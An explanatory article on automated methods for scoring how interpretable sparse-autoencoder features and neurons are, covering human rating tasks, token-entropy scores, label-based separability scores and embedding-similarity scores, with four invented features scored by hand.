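# Automated scoring of feature interpretability without human judges

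## What is being scored, and the human judgement that a score replaces

Automated scoring of feature interpretability uses numerical scores to estimate how well a person could understand one small part of a neural network, without asking a person. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside trained networks, needs these methods because researchers now split a single network into more parts than any team could read through. They rely on the scores to show that the parts make sense.

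### Features and dictionaries

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, and gives each one an ID number from a fixed list. A leading space usually belongs to the token, so " bank" in mid-sentence and "bank" at the start of a line can have different IDs. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates that list at each layer.

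A feature is one learned direction or unit in this internal activity. Researchers can measure its strength, called its activation, on any input. The activation is one number per token and is zero for most tokens. A passage on which it is above zero is called an activating example. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes a feature as a detector that lights up when the model recognizes a specific concept. This description is useful, but it assumes that the feature detects a single concept, which is what a score should test.

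The most obvious candidate for a feature is a neuron, a single position in the list of numbers, but neurons mostly make poor features because they often respond to several unrelated meanings. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a unit is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to one meaning is called monosemantic. A common explanation for the mixing is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

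A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It is a small second network that works on the first one's activity in two steps. An encoder takes the activity vector x and computes an activation fᵢ(x) for each feature in a large dictionary, with negative values set to zero. A decoder then rebuilds x by multiplying each activation by that feature's own direction dᵢ and adding everything up, along with a constant b:

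x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Training penalizes both reconstruction error and the total amount of activation, which pushes the SAE to rebuild each vector from only a few features. The objective does not include meaning, so training does not guarantee that any given SAE's features will be understandable. Some researchers therefore avoid the word "feature" for what an SAE learns. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" for the learned direction, to distinguish it from the concept it may or may not match.

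The dictionaries are big. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 of these features were active on any one token. The Gemma Scope 2 release has dictionaries of at least 16,000 features for every layer of five models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, added another suite for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

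Rating the live features in the 34-million dictionary by hand would take one person almost a century, and that dictionary covers only one layer of one model. About 65% of its features were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million to rate. The estimate assumes one minute per feature and 2,000 hours of work a year. Studies with human raters are orders of magnitude smaller. Bricken and colleagues had one person score 412 slices of 162 features and neurons, and described the work as labor intensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, needed more than 1,900 paid participants and 130,000 responses to cover 767 units.

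### Four properties that one number can blur

People who call a feature interpretable may mean any of four things: that its examples look coherent, that it has a single meaning, that a description predicts it, or that it plays an understandable role in the model's computation. A feature can have some of these properties and lack others.

Coherence is the easiest to find. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were all about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from a set of novels described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list seemed to support a clear interpretation, but the interpretation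 was different for each dataset. Across four datasets, the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns. Patterns were as common for randomly chosen directions as for neurons, with both annotators seeing one in 82% of the top-ten lists for directions, 80% of those for neurons and 14% of lists of randomly chosen sentences.

Saying that a unit has a single meaning is a stronger claim than saying that its list of examples is coherent, and testing it takes examples from more than one kind of text and from the whole range of activation. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to anyone who inspects only the strongest examples. There is also a question about what counts as one meaning. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes polysemantic units from polysemous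 words, which have several meanings. "Space", for example, can mean where astronauts walk or the gap between two teeth. The paper's benchmark counts it as an error when an SAE's most active feature is the same for both senses.

Predictability from a description is a separate property. It requires that someone who has read the description can tell where the feature will be active in new text. Predictions can fail because the feature is active where the description doesn't apply, or inactive where it does. One feature studied by Bricken and colleagues responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, so its specificity is good. Its sensitivity is weaker. Someone predicting from the description "Arabic script" would wrongly expect the feature to be active at several occurrences of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a second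 feature fires instead.

A feature that can be predicted from its description doesn't necessarily have a single meaning, since a description with an "or" in it may predict a polysemantic feature well. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, also question whether an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits into a short sentence. They consider it enough that a person can grasp the feature intuitively and so tell activating examples from non-activating ones.

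None of this measures the feature's role in the computation. An SAE learns from activations alone, so in principle a feature could track some regularity of the text that the network never uses. To find out, researchers have to switch the feature off, or hold it at a high value, and see how the output changes. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) requires such an intervention for any causal claim. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for this requirement. In many settings, features from SAEs trained on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored about as well as features from trained networks.

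### How people judge

Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they trusted no metric more than human judgement, and Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard. In practice, human judgement means one of three procedures.

Word intrusion is the oldest. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, designed it for topic models, which are statistical models that sort the vocabulary of a document collection into themes. The procedure runs as follows:

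1. Pick a topic and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder, a word with low probability in this topic but high probability in some other one, so that its rarity does not give it away.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask a person which one does not belong.
4. Repeat with several people. The topic's score is the share who pick the intruder.

Given dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, nearly everyone picks apple as the intruder. If the five topic words have nothing in common, people guess, and the score falls towards one in six. Chang and colleagues gave each task to eight workers, so a topic on which seven of them spot the intruder scores 0.875. In the same study, the type of model that was generally best at predicting unseen documents did worst with the human judges. A good statistical fit did not ensure understandable topics, which gives SAE researchers a reason not to infer interpretability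 from a low reconstruction error.

The two-alternative image task applies the same idea to vision. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants see reference images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly. They have to say which of two new images activates the unit strongly and rate their confidence on a three-step scale. Participants were right 92% of the time when the references were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images optimized to activate the unit, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are close to a ceiling by design, since the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues tested every unit with 30 people and used the share of correct answers as its interpretability score.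 They found that performance fell steeply when they chose less extreme images.

Neither task requires the participant to name anything. Direct rating on a rubric does. Bricken and colleagues' annotator, who did not know whether a given item was a feature or a neuron, first formed an interpretation and then gave points for:

- confidence in the interpretation (0–3)
- how well the strongly activating tokens fit it (0–5)
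- how well the output tokens that the feature promotes fit it (0–3)
- whether any output tokens that did not fit at least had clearly weaker effects (0–1)
- how specific the interpretation is (0–3)

The maximum is 14, because the one-point item applies only when the output tokens fit imperfectly. The median neuron scored 0, and the median slice of a feature scored 12. This rubric covers more than the intrusion tasks do, including some of the feature's effect on the output, but the total doesn't show which items earned the points. A total of 8 can come from full marks for confidence and for the activating tokens, with zero for the rest. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses separate five-point ratings for fit to the input and fit to the output, given to 40 features by two researchers who were blind to each other's labels.

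Human judges also disagree with each other. For 38% of the random sets of sentences in the BERT study, the two annotators disagreed about whether there was any pattern. In *From Input to Output*, the raters' plausibility scores for interpretations were within one point of each other on 92.5% of features, but the raters agreed on how a feature's input side relates to its output side only 70% of the time. An automated score that matched one rater exactly would also reproduce that rater's quirks.

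### What replaces the people, and what to ask of it

The automated substitutes fall into three groups. Token-entropy scores measure how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. Embedding scores use a separate model to turn each example into a vector, and measure whether the activating examples lie close together. For language-model scores, a language model replaces the human, either by writing an explanation that is then tested or by judging the examples directly.

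Any of these scores can be unreliable or invalid. A score is reliable if a feature keeps its value when a researcher changes something that should not matter, such as which activating examples are drawn. It is valid if a high value indicates the property that the researcher claims it does. The number of letters in a feature's strongest token, for example, is a very reliable score but not a valid measure of interpretability. Validity requires reliability, because a ranking of features that is reshuffled by a fresh draw of examples cannot be tracking a property of the features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) therefore test only reliability and treat it as a precondition for any claim of validity.

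Whether a score is valid depends on what it is meant to measure. Paulo and Belrose accept language-model judges only to the extent that their verdicts correlate strongly with those of people. Agreement with people is a sensible standard for scoring a feature's coherence, and probably for scoring whether it has a single meaning. It doesn't work for scoring a feature's role in the computation, because people can't see that role from activating examples either.

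### Four invented features

The following four features are invented and small enough to score by hand. Each has ten activating and ten non-activating examples. Every activating example contains exactly one active token, with activation 1. Real features are messier, and their weaker activations tend to fit an interpretation less well than their strong ones.

| Feature | Active tokens | Surrounding texts |
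|---|---|---|
| BANK | the single token " bank", ten times | five about money, five about rivers |
| LATE | ten different words for being overdue (" late", " overdue", " delayed", " belated" and so on), one token each | ten different topics |
| LONDON | one word that the tokenizer delivers as five token IDs (" London", "London", " london", "london", " LONDON"), two examples each | ten different topics |
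| MIXED | ten different tokens, such as " rook" and " pawn" or " flour" and " simmer" | five about chess, five recipes |

Of the four, a person would surely call LATE monosemantic, because every example expresses the same idea even though the words and topics all differ. They would say the same of LONDON, since few readers would notice that capitals and spaces had produced five different IDs. MIXED is polysemantic, unless somebody can think of a link between chess and cooking that also rules out everything else.

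BANK is the hard case. A rater who writes down "the word bank" has a confident, specific interpretation that fits all ten examples and would earn full marks for the activating tokens on the 14-point rubric. But Chang and colleagues told their participants to attend to what words mean and ignore spelling, and a rater following that instruction would find two unrelated meanings, a lender and a riverside. Minegishi and colleagues' benchmark would also treat these as separate meanings. BANK is therefore not monosemantic if the term means responding to one meaning, though someone who only wants to know what activates the feature may still be happy with it.

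## Scores from the entropy of a feature's tokens

Token entropy is the cheapest of the automated scores. It needs no second model, only activations that a researcher has usually collected already.

### The procedure

1. Collect the feature's activating examples, usually those with the highest activations.
2. For each token ID t, add up the feature's activation on every occurrence of t.
3. Divide each sum by the total over all tokens. The result, p(t), is the share of the activation that falls on t.
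4. Compute H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t), skipping tokens whose share is zero.

H is the entropy in bits. It is 0 if all the activation is on one token. For n tokens, the maximum is log₂ n, reached when they have equal shares of the activation. The effective number of tokens, 2^H, is easier to picture. It is the number of equally active tokens that would give the same entropy. A feature with 90% of its activation on " bank" and 10% on " banks" has an entropy of 0.47 bits, or 1.4 effective tokens.

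Heap and colleagues computed this form of the score on the same top examples that a language model had used to write each feature's explanation. They had noticed that many SAE features are active on only one or a few tokens, and wanted a simple measure of how complex a feature is. They treat entropy as a rough sign of abstractness but warn that it doesn't measure abstractness directly, and they don't present it as a measure of monosemanticity.

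The score depends on whether tokens are weighted by activation and on the base of the logarithm. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, count how often each token ID occurs where the feature is active and ignore how strong the activation is. If a feature had activation 9 on " late" and 1 on each of nine other words, weighting by activation would give 6 effective tokens, and counting would give 10. Five equally active tokens have an entropy of 2.32 in bits, and ten have an entropy of 2.30 with natural logarithms, so an entropy reported as "2.3" without a unit could refer to either case.

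The number of examples also limits how high the score can be. Ten examples with one active token each can give at most 3.32 bits, even if the feature would be more varied in a larger sample. Two features' scores are therefore comparable only if they come from about the same number of active tokens.

### The four features, scored

| Feature | Shares p(t) | Entropy H (bits) | Effective tokens 2^H |
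|---|---|---|---|
| BANK | one token at 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| LONDON | five tokens at 0.2 | 2.32 | 5 |
| LATE | ten tokens at 0.1 | 3.32 | 10 |
| MIXED | ten tokens at 0.1 | 3.32 | 10 |

This ranking is a poor measure of monosemanticity. BANK ranks as the purest feature, though it covers both lenders and riversides, because both senses share a token ID. LONDON scores as if it covered five things, but all of its 2.32 bits come from differences in capitals and spaces, which some researchers merge before counting. The worst failure is that LATE, which covers one idea in many words, ties with MIXED, which covers two unrelated topics. The formula uses only the tokens' shares, so replacing the ten words for lateness with ten random words would give the same score.

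### Entropy by layer, and against fuzzing scores

What the score does pick up is a difference between early and late layers. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the trained models, average entropy rose with depth. This is what one would expect if early layers mostly hold the identity of the current token and later layers add context. (In networks with randomized weights, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way.)

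The results of *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this pattern. The researchers searched 3.9 million features from six models for those dominated by one word and its variants. In GPT2-Small, an early OpenAI model, 91% of these features were in the first layer. They were less concentrated in Gemma-2-2B, so the sharp drop after the first layer may be specific to GPT2-Small.

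A feature with high entropy is active on many tokens. It may express an abstract idea, or it may be noise. Heap and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced each token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, with new random noise each time the token occurred. No feature could then respond consistently to anything in the text, and entropy was high at all layers.

Separating the two requires a second score. Heap and colleagues' appendix plots the entropy of individual features from Pythia-6.9b against their fuzzing scores. In fuzzing, a language model reads a feature's explanation and judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit it. The score here is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating item ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one, with 0.5 as chance. The features from the noise control had high entropy and low fuzzing scores. In the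 trained model, features that were active on more tokens tended to have somewhat worse explanations, but the relationship was weak, and some features had both high entropy and high fuzzing scores. These are real features like LATE, active on many tokens that a single description covers. Anyone who used low entropy as a substitute for a fuzzing score would discard them. The negative relationship was clearer in the randomized networks, which had no comparable group.

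### Is low entropy good?

Researchers disagree, and the disagreement is mostly about what they want a feature for.

*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* treats a feature that is active on a single vocabulary item as an extreme case of monosemanticity. Switching such features off lowered the model's score for the matching token in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer and SAE that Cho and colleagues tested. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also favors low entropy, but measures it on the output side. It labels a feature semantic only if the entropy over the 100 tokens that the feature promotes most is low and the feature meets two similarity criteria.

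Others treat low entropy as a warning that a feature may only detect particular tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) took the top 100 candidate "reasoning" features in each of several settings and inserted the tokens that most activate them into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the setting, 45% to 90% of the candidates became significantly more active. A feature that responds to the word "wait" wherever it occurs may be a pure detector of that word, but it is not evidence that the model represents doubt.

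Features with similar entropy vary in quality. For example, a feature for a whole word and a feature for a meaningless fragment can both have entropy near zero. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed, and separated features that reappeared in nearly every run from those that reappeared in almost none. Both groups had a low-entropy cluster and a high-entropy cluster. The reproducible features ranged from single words and tight groups of synonyms to broader concepts, while the others ranged from punctuation to brittle fragments of words.

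Zero entropy also doesn't prove that a feature ignores context. A feature active on " bank" only in passages about money would have the same entropy as BANK, but it would have to use the surrounding words. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) propose a different entropy that could detect this use of context. They take up to 128 tokens of context ending at an activation and compute how strongly the activation would respond to a small change in the input at each position. They convert these sensitivities to shares of the total, take the entropy over positions, and average over the feature's 32 strongest activations. The score is low for a feature that depends only on the current token and high for one that draws on the whole passage. The average score rises with depth and levels off around the middle layers. When a contextual reasoning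 feature was paired with a token-driven one, the contextual feature scored higher in 73–84% of pairs. The method needs gradients through the model, so it takes more compute than counting tokens, but it is probably the better choice for claims about abstractness.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that only two criteria define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Token entropy tests neither criterion, so by this standard it is at most evidence of monosemanticity. The passages it summarizes would have to be examined some other way.

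### Replacing tokens with labelled concepts

The problem with BANK and LATE arises because tokens do not correspond exactly to meanings, so an obvious fix is to count meanings instead. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) could do this exactly because it used artificial inputs with known underlying features. It divides a neuron's largest response to any single feature by the sum of its responses to all features, so a purely monosemantic neuron scores 1. Researchers do not have a list of the underlying features for real networks, so they use datasets that people have labelled.

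The entropy score can be adapted to image features by summing activation by class label instead of token ID and keeping the same formula. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) does this with the class labels of datasets such as ImageNet. *FailSAE* (2026) uses label entropy to compare two SAEs with 49,152 features each. The average was 2.598 for a standard SAE and 1.955 for one trained to help predict the model's failures. The paper presents the lower average as a sign of more class-specific features.

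Whether this corrects the ranking depends on the labels. If the four invented features were scored with labels for the topic of each text, BANK and MIXED would each get 1 bit, for two equally common topics, and LATE and LONDON would each get 3.32 bits, for ten. The two features that a person would call monosemantic would then rank last. With labels for the concept that each active token expresses, LATE and LONDON would get 0 bits, BANK 1, and MIXED at least 1, which is close to how a person would rank them. But choosing those labels requires knowing beforehand what kinds of meaning the features might have.

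In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) compute entropy from correlations instead of summed activation. They studied features of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. For each feature, they correlated its activation with each of 14 diagnostic labels, took absolute values, rescaled them to add up to 1, and computed the entropy. The average was 2.25 bits for SAE features and 2.38 for MedCLIP's own units, or about 4.8 effective labels against 5.2. The improvement is small, and they had chosen the SAE configuration for its low entropy. The rescaling also discards the strength of the correlations, so a feature with one very weak correlation and thirteen much weaker ones would still score as highly specific.

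The Jensen–Shannon separability score uses the whole distribution of activation strengths. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compute it for each unit as follows:

1. For each of k labelled concepts c, estimate the distribution f_c of the unit's activation on items with that label.
2. Average the k distributions into a mixture M.
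3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(f_c). It is 0 if all the distributions are the same, and log₂ k if none of them overlap.
4. Take √(JSD / log₂ k), which lies between 0 and 1. If all of the unit's activations belong to one concept, set the score to 1.

They tested Google's Gemma-2-2B on five datasets, with labels for parts of speech, named entities, news topics, emotions and encyclopedia categories. The model's own neurons averaged between 0.31 and 0.41, depending on the dataset, and features from an SAE with a dictionary of about 65,000 averaged between 0.45 and 0.71. Some of that gap may come from the special rule in the last step, which automatically gives a score of 1 to a feature that is active on only one labelled item. SAEs are designed so that each feature is rarely active.

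A feature can also score well by responding to several concepts at different strengths, which not everyone would call monosemantic. MIXED has activation 1 on both chess and cooking, so it scores 0 on those two labels. If its activation on cooking were 5, the two distributions would no longer overlap, and it would score 1. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this because, they argue, a unit shared between concepts can still distinguish them by activation strength. That is a reasonable position for someone who wants to remove a concept from a model. In their experiments, average separability correlated at 0.77 with how selectively they could suppress one concept when they dampened activations according to strength, and at 0.66 when they removed the relevant units completely. Both correlations pool SAEs with ordinary neurons, so they don't show that the score can find the best features within one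 SAE.

The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) starts from a concept and looks for its feature. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, take texts with and without the concept and train a decision tree, a classifier that asks a series of yes/no questions, to tell them apart from the features' activations. The score combines three quantities:

- capacity: the accuracy a₀ of the single best feature
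- local disentanglement: 2 × (a₀ − a₁), where a₁ is the best single-feature accuracy after removal of that feature
- global disentanglement: 1 minus the average gain in accuracy over a₀ as the tree uses more features

FMS is the capacity multiplied by the mean of the other two. For one pretrained SAE the values were 0.75, 0.10 and 0.79, which gives an FMS of about 0.34. An ordinary SAE averaged 0.27 over three datasets (toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information), and one trained with the concept labels averaged 0.52. Removing the ordinary SAE's best feature barely lowered accuracy, since other features carried nearly the same information.

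If no feature carried any information about a concept, the FMS would still be 0.25, because accuracy would stay at 0.5 throughout, local disentanglement would be 0 and global disentanglement would be 1. The ordinary SAE scored only slightly higher, at 0.27, even though its best feature was right 70% of the time. That SAE was also unusually dense, with 2,048 of its 24,576 features active at once. FMS penalizes a concept that is divided among several features, even if each has a single meaning. Härle and colleagues suggest that this happens with toxicity, which may split into categories such as hate speech and profanity.

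All these scores capture meaning better, but they depend on labels. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, name this as the main limitation of both the Jensen–Shannon score and FMS. Annotation is expensive, and the labels probably miss what most features respond to, since the text datasets above have at most 24 labels each while the SAEs tested on them have tens of thousands of features. A feature that responds only to semicolons would look very impure on a dataset labelled by news topic, because semicolons occur in every topic. Labels are most useful where the concepts of interest are few and known beforehand, as with a fixed list of diagnoses.

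### When to compute token entropy

Token entropy is worth computing whenever the activations are already on disk, mainly as a companion to another score. A dictionary full of single-token features can score very well on explanation-based tests, because an explanation like "the word papers" is easy to write and check. Reporting the explanation score separately for features below and above, say, 1 bit would show how much of the average comes from such features. Entropy is also a quick check on ambitious claims. If a supposed reasoning feature has two effective tokens, it should be tested on those tokens in unrelated text before anyone builds on it.

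Average token entropy is a poor basis for choosing between two SAEs, because the one with the lower average may just have more features for individual words. A paper that reports it should state the number of examples, the base of the logarithm, whether activations are weighted or counted, and whether token variants are merged.

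## Scores from the similarity of text and image embeddings

Embedding scores are meant to capture meaning, which token entropy ignores, without the labels that concept-based scores need. Embedding models are trained to give similar vectors to similar texts or images, so if a feature has one meaning, its activating examples should have similar vectors even if they contain different tokens.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The scores differ mainly in which examples they compare and whether they also use examples on which the feature is inactive.

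### Averaging over pairs

The simplest version is the clarity measure that Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, propose for vision models. They take the images that activate a unit most strongly, crop each one to the region responsible for the activation, embed the crops, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs. There is a shortcut for large sets. Scale the n vectors to length 1, average them, and let m be the length of the average. Then

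clarity = (n·m² − 1) / (n − 1)

which gives the same number without computing every pair.

The MonoSemanticity score (MS) does without a cut-off for the strongest images, since no single number suits both narrow and broad features. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, compute it over a large image set:

1. Embed all N images and compute the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ of every pair.
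2. Rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. This gives each image a weight aᵢ.
3. Average the similarities, weighting each pair by the product of its two weights: MS = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ, over all pairs of different images.

The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs, N(N − 1), instead of by the summed weights. With that divisor no feature could score 1, because at least one image always has weight 0. The paper reports scores of 1.00 and describes MS as a weighted average, so its results almost certainly came from the version above.

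Pach and colleagues applied MS to CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, and embedded the images with DINOv2, a vision model from Meta. The best of CLIP's neurons scored 0.01. The best SAE feature scored at least 0.57 even when the SAE had only as many features as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. SAE features scored far lower on average, between 0.12 and 0.23 in the last layer, depending on the SAE, while neurons in that layer averaged 0.0135. Sparser SAEs averaged higher, with 0.37 for one active feature per image and 0.07 for 50. But the SAE with one active feature reproduced only 31% of the variance in the activity, while the one with 50 reproduced 75%.

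The gap in scores between neurons and features is probably exaggerated. A CLIP neuron has some activation on almost every image, and the rescaling gives a positive weight to every image above the minimum activation. Its score is therefore close to the average similarity of the whole image set. This explains why the neurons' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.0002 to 0.0004. A neuron whose twenty strongest images all showed parrots would still score about 0.01, because tens of thousands of other images would outweigh them. An SAE feature is inactive on most images, so those images get no weight.

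The perfect scores also need checking, because a feature that is active on just two nearly identical images gets an MS close to 1. In the widest SAEs the lowest scores fell too, to as little as −0.14, and extremes in both directions are expected when averaging over very few pairs. Reporting how many images contribute to each score would show whether this explains the extremes.

### Matching queries to two reference sets

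The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) automates the two-alternative image task, in which participants choose which of two new images activates a unit strongly. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replace the participant with an image similarity function f:

1. Take the 200 images that activate the unit most and the 200 that activate it least. Within each group, keep the 20 least extreme images as queries and use the other 180 as references.
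2. Build 20 tasks, each with a strongly activating query q⁺, a weakly activating query q⁻, nine strongly activating references and nine weakly activating ones.
3. For each query q, let D(q) be its mean similarity to the strong references minus its mean similarity to the weak ones.
4. Turn the difference into a probability of choosing correctly, p = σ(α·(D(q⁺) − D(q⁻))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).
5. Average p over the 20 tasks.

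A score of 0.5 means that similarity does not help in choosing. The similarity function is DreamSim, which takes the cosine similarity of features from several vision networks fine-tuned on people's similarity judgements. The only fitted parameter is α, which sets how confident the choices are. Zimmermann and colleagues chose its value using 5% of the units that people had rated, so that the scores would cover roughly the same range as human scores.

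The reported α = 0.16 can't simply multiply the cosines. D(q⁺) − D(q⁻) is at most 4, so p would never exceed 0.65, but the 42 highest-scoring units in each of two networks averaged 0.99. The value may be a divisor, or the code may scale the similarities differently, so anyone who reimplements the score should refit α.

The method let Zimmermann and colleagues score more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, using less than an hour of GPU time per model on average. They estimated that doing the same with human participants would cost over a billion dollars. Average MIS per model ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and models that classified images better tended to score lower. An untrained network scored above chance, apparently because its units respond to color. A high MIS can therefore come from a very simple visual property.

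In an exploratory comparison, they found no systematic difference between a layer's original units and the features of two kinds of SAE. This seems to conflict with the very large gap that Pach and colleagues found, though the studies examined different models. The choice of images probably explains part of the discrepancy. MIS uses only images from the extremes of a unit's activation range, where ordinary neurons often look coherent too, whereas MS for a neuron covers almost all images. Whether SAEs appear to help could therefore depend on which score a researcher chooses.

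Paulo and Belrose adapted the MIS design to text. Their example embedding scoring uses the same quantity D(q), with one set of activating passages and one of random non-activating passages as references:

D(q) = mean cosine of q with the activating passages − mean cosine of q with the non-activating passages

They skip the sigmoid, rank the queries by D and report the AUROC, so no parameter has to be fitted. Their embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has only 22 million parameters, so the method is much faster than asking a language model.

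They also tested how the score depends on activation strength, using features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. For each feature, they sorted the activating examples by activation, split them into ten equal groups (deciles), and drew all the activating examples in each test from a single decile. Passages from higher deciles were easier to distinguish from non-activating ones.

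A second test replaced the non-activating passages with activating passages from another decile. The AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.70 when one of the deciles was the highest, and close to 0.5 otherwise, even for deciles that were far apart. The embedding model was probably missing a real difference, because a language model given a similar task could tell the strongest examples from the weakest. Without that comparison, a result near 0.5 could also be explained by features that mean the same thing at every strength, since these should produce it too. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the difference lies in the active token, to which the embedding model is not very sensitive, while the surrounding context is similar across deciles. They think the method tends to underestimate interpretability. Its scores also agree less well with people's scores than a language model's do.

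### Why two meanings can beat one

Suppose a text embedding model gives pairs of examples from the four invented features a cosine similarity of 0.6 if the two texts have the same topic, 0.3 if they share only a word, 0.2 if they share only an idea, and 0.1 if they share nothing. These numbers are invented, but their order is plausible for a model that embeds whole passages. Ten examples make 45 pairs.

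| Feature | Similarities of the 45 pairs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| BANK | 20 at 0.6 (same topic), 25 at 0.3 (same word) | 0.43 |
| MIXED | 20 at 0.6 (same topic), 25 at 0.1 (nothing) | 0.32 |
| LONDON | 45 at 0.3 (same word) | 0.30 |
| LATE | 45 at 0.2 (same idea) | 0.20 |

The two features with two meanings score highest, and LATE, which expresses one idea in ten settings, scores lowest. Clarity would give the same values, and so would MS if the other images or texts in the set had zero activation, since all ten activating examples have activation 1.

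This happens because the average rises when examples share a topic. BANK and MIXED each have two topics with five examples per topic, so 20 of the 45 pairs in each share a topic. LATE and LONDON have no such pairs. With many examples split equally among c topics, about 1/c of the pairs share a topic, so a feature with two completely unrelated meanings still gets about half the increase in the score that a single topic would give.

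Example embedding scoring would not correct the ranking. If the non-activating texts share nothing with each other or with the activating ones, each of them has D = 0, while an activating text has D = 0.33 for BANK, 0.22 for MIXED, 0.20 for LONDON and 0.10 for LATE. All four features therefore get an AUROC of 1. In real data the similarities vary from pair to pair, and LATE's AUROC would fall below 1 first because its margin is the smallest.

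Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge the problem with LATE, noting that clarity is low for a very abstract concept whose examples seem unrelated at first glance. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) found a real case. They applied MS to an SAE with 50 features, trained on a shopping recommender's vectors for fashion products. A language model labelled one feature "women's apparel" from the products that activated it most strongly, but the feature had one of the lowest scores, 0.076 in a range from about 0.075 to 0.201. The products shared a category but were spread widely in the embedding space. Alfasi and colleagues conclude that MS measures geometric coherence rather than whether a feature has a consistent label.

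An average over all pairs cannot show how many meanings there are, which is the problem with BANK and MIXED. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) finds the same weakness in scores based on written explanations.

### Splitting the examples first

Grouping the examples before averaging can reveal separate meanings. Dreyer and colleagues call their version polysemanticity, and lower values are better:

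1. Embed the examples and divide them into two clusters with a standard clustering algorithm.
2. Add up the vectors in each cluster.
3. Subtract the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1.

If both clusters show the same thing, their sums point in nearly the same direction and the result is close to 0. With the similarities above and two clusters of five equal-length vectors each, the result is 0.32 for LONDON, 0.44 for LATE, 0.56 for BANK and 0.85 for MIXED. A person would probably choose the same order. In a user study, the measure was also better than plain clarity at detecting units that people considered polysemantic.

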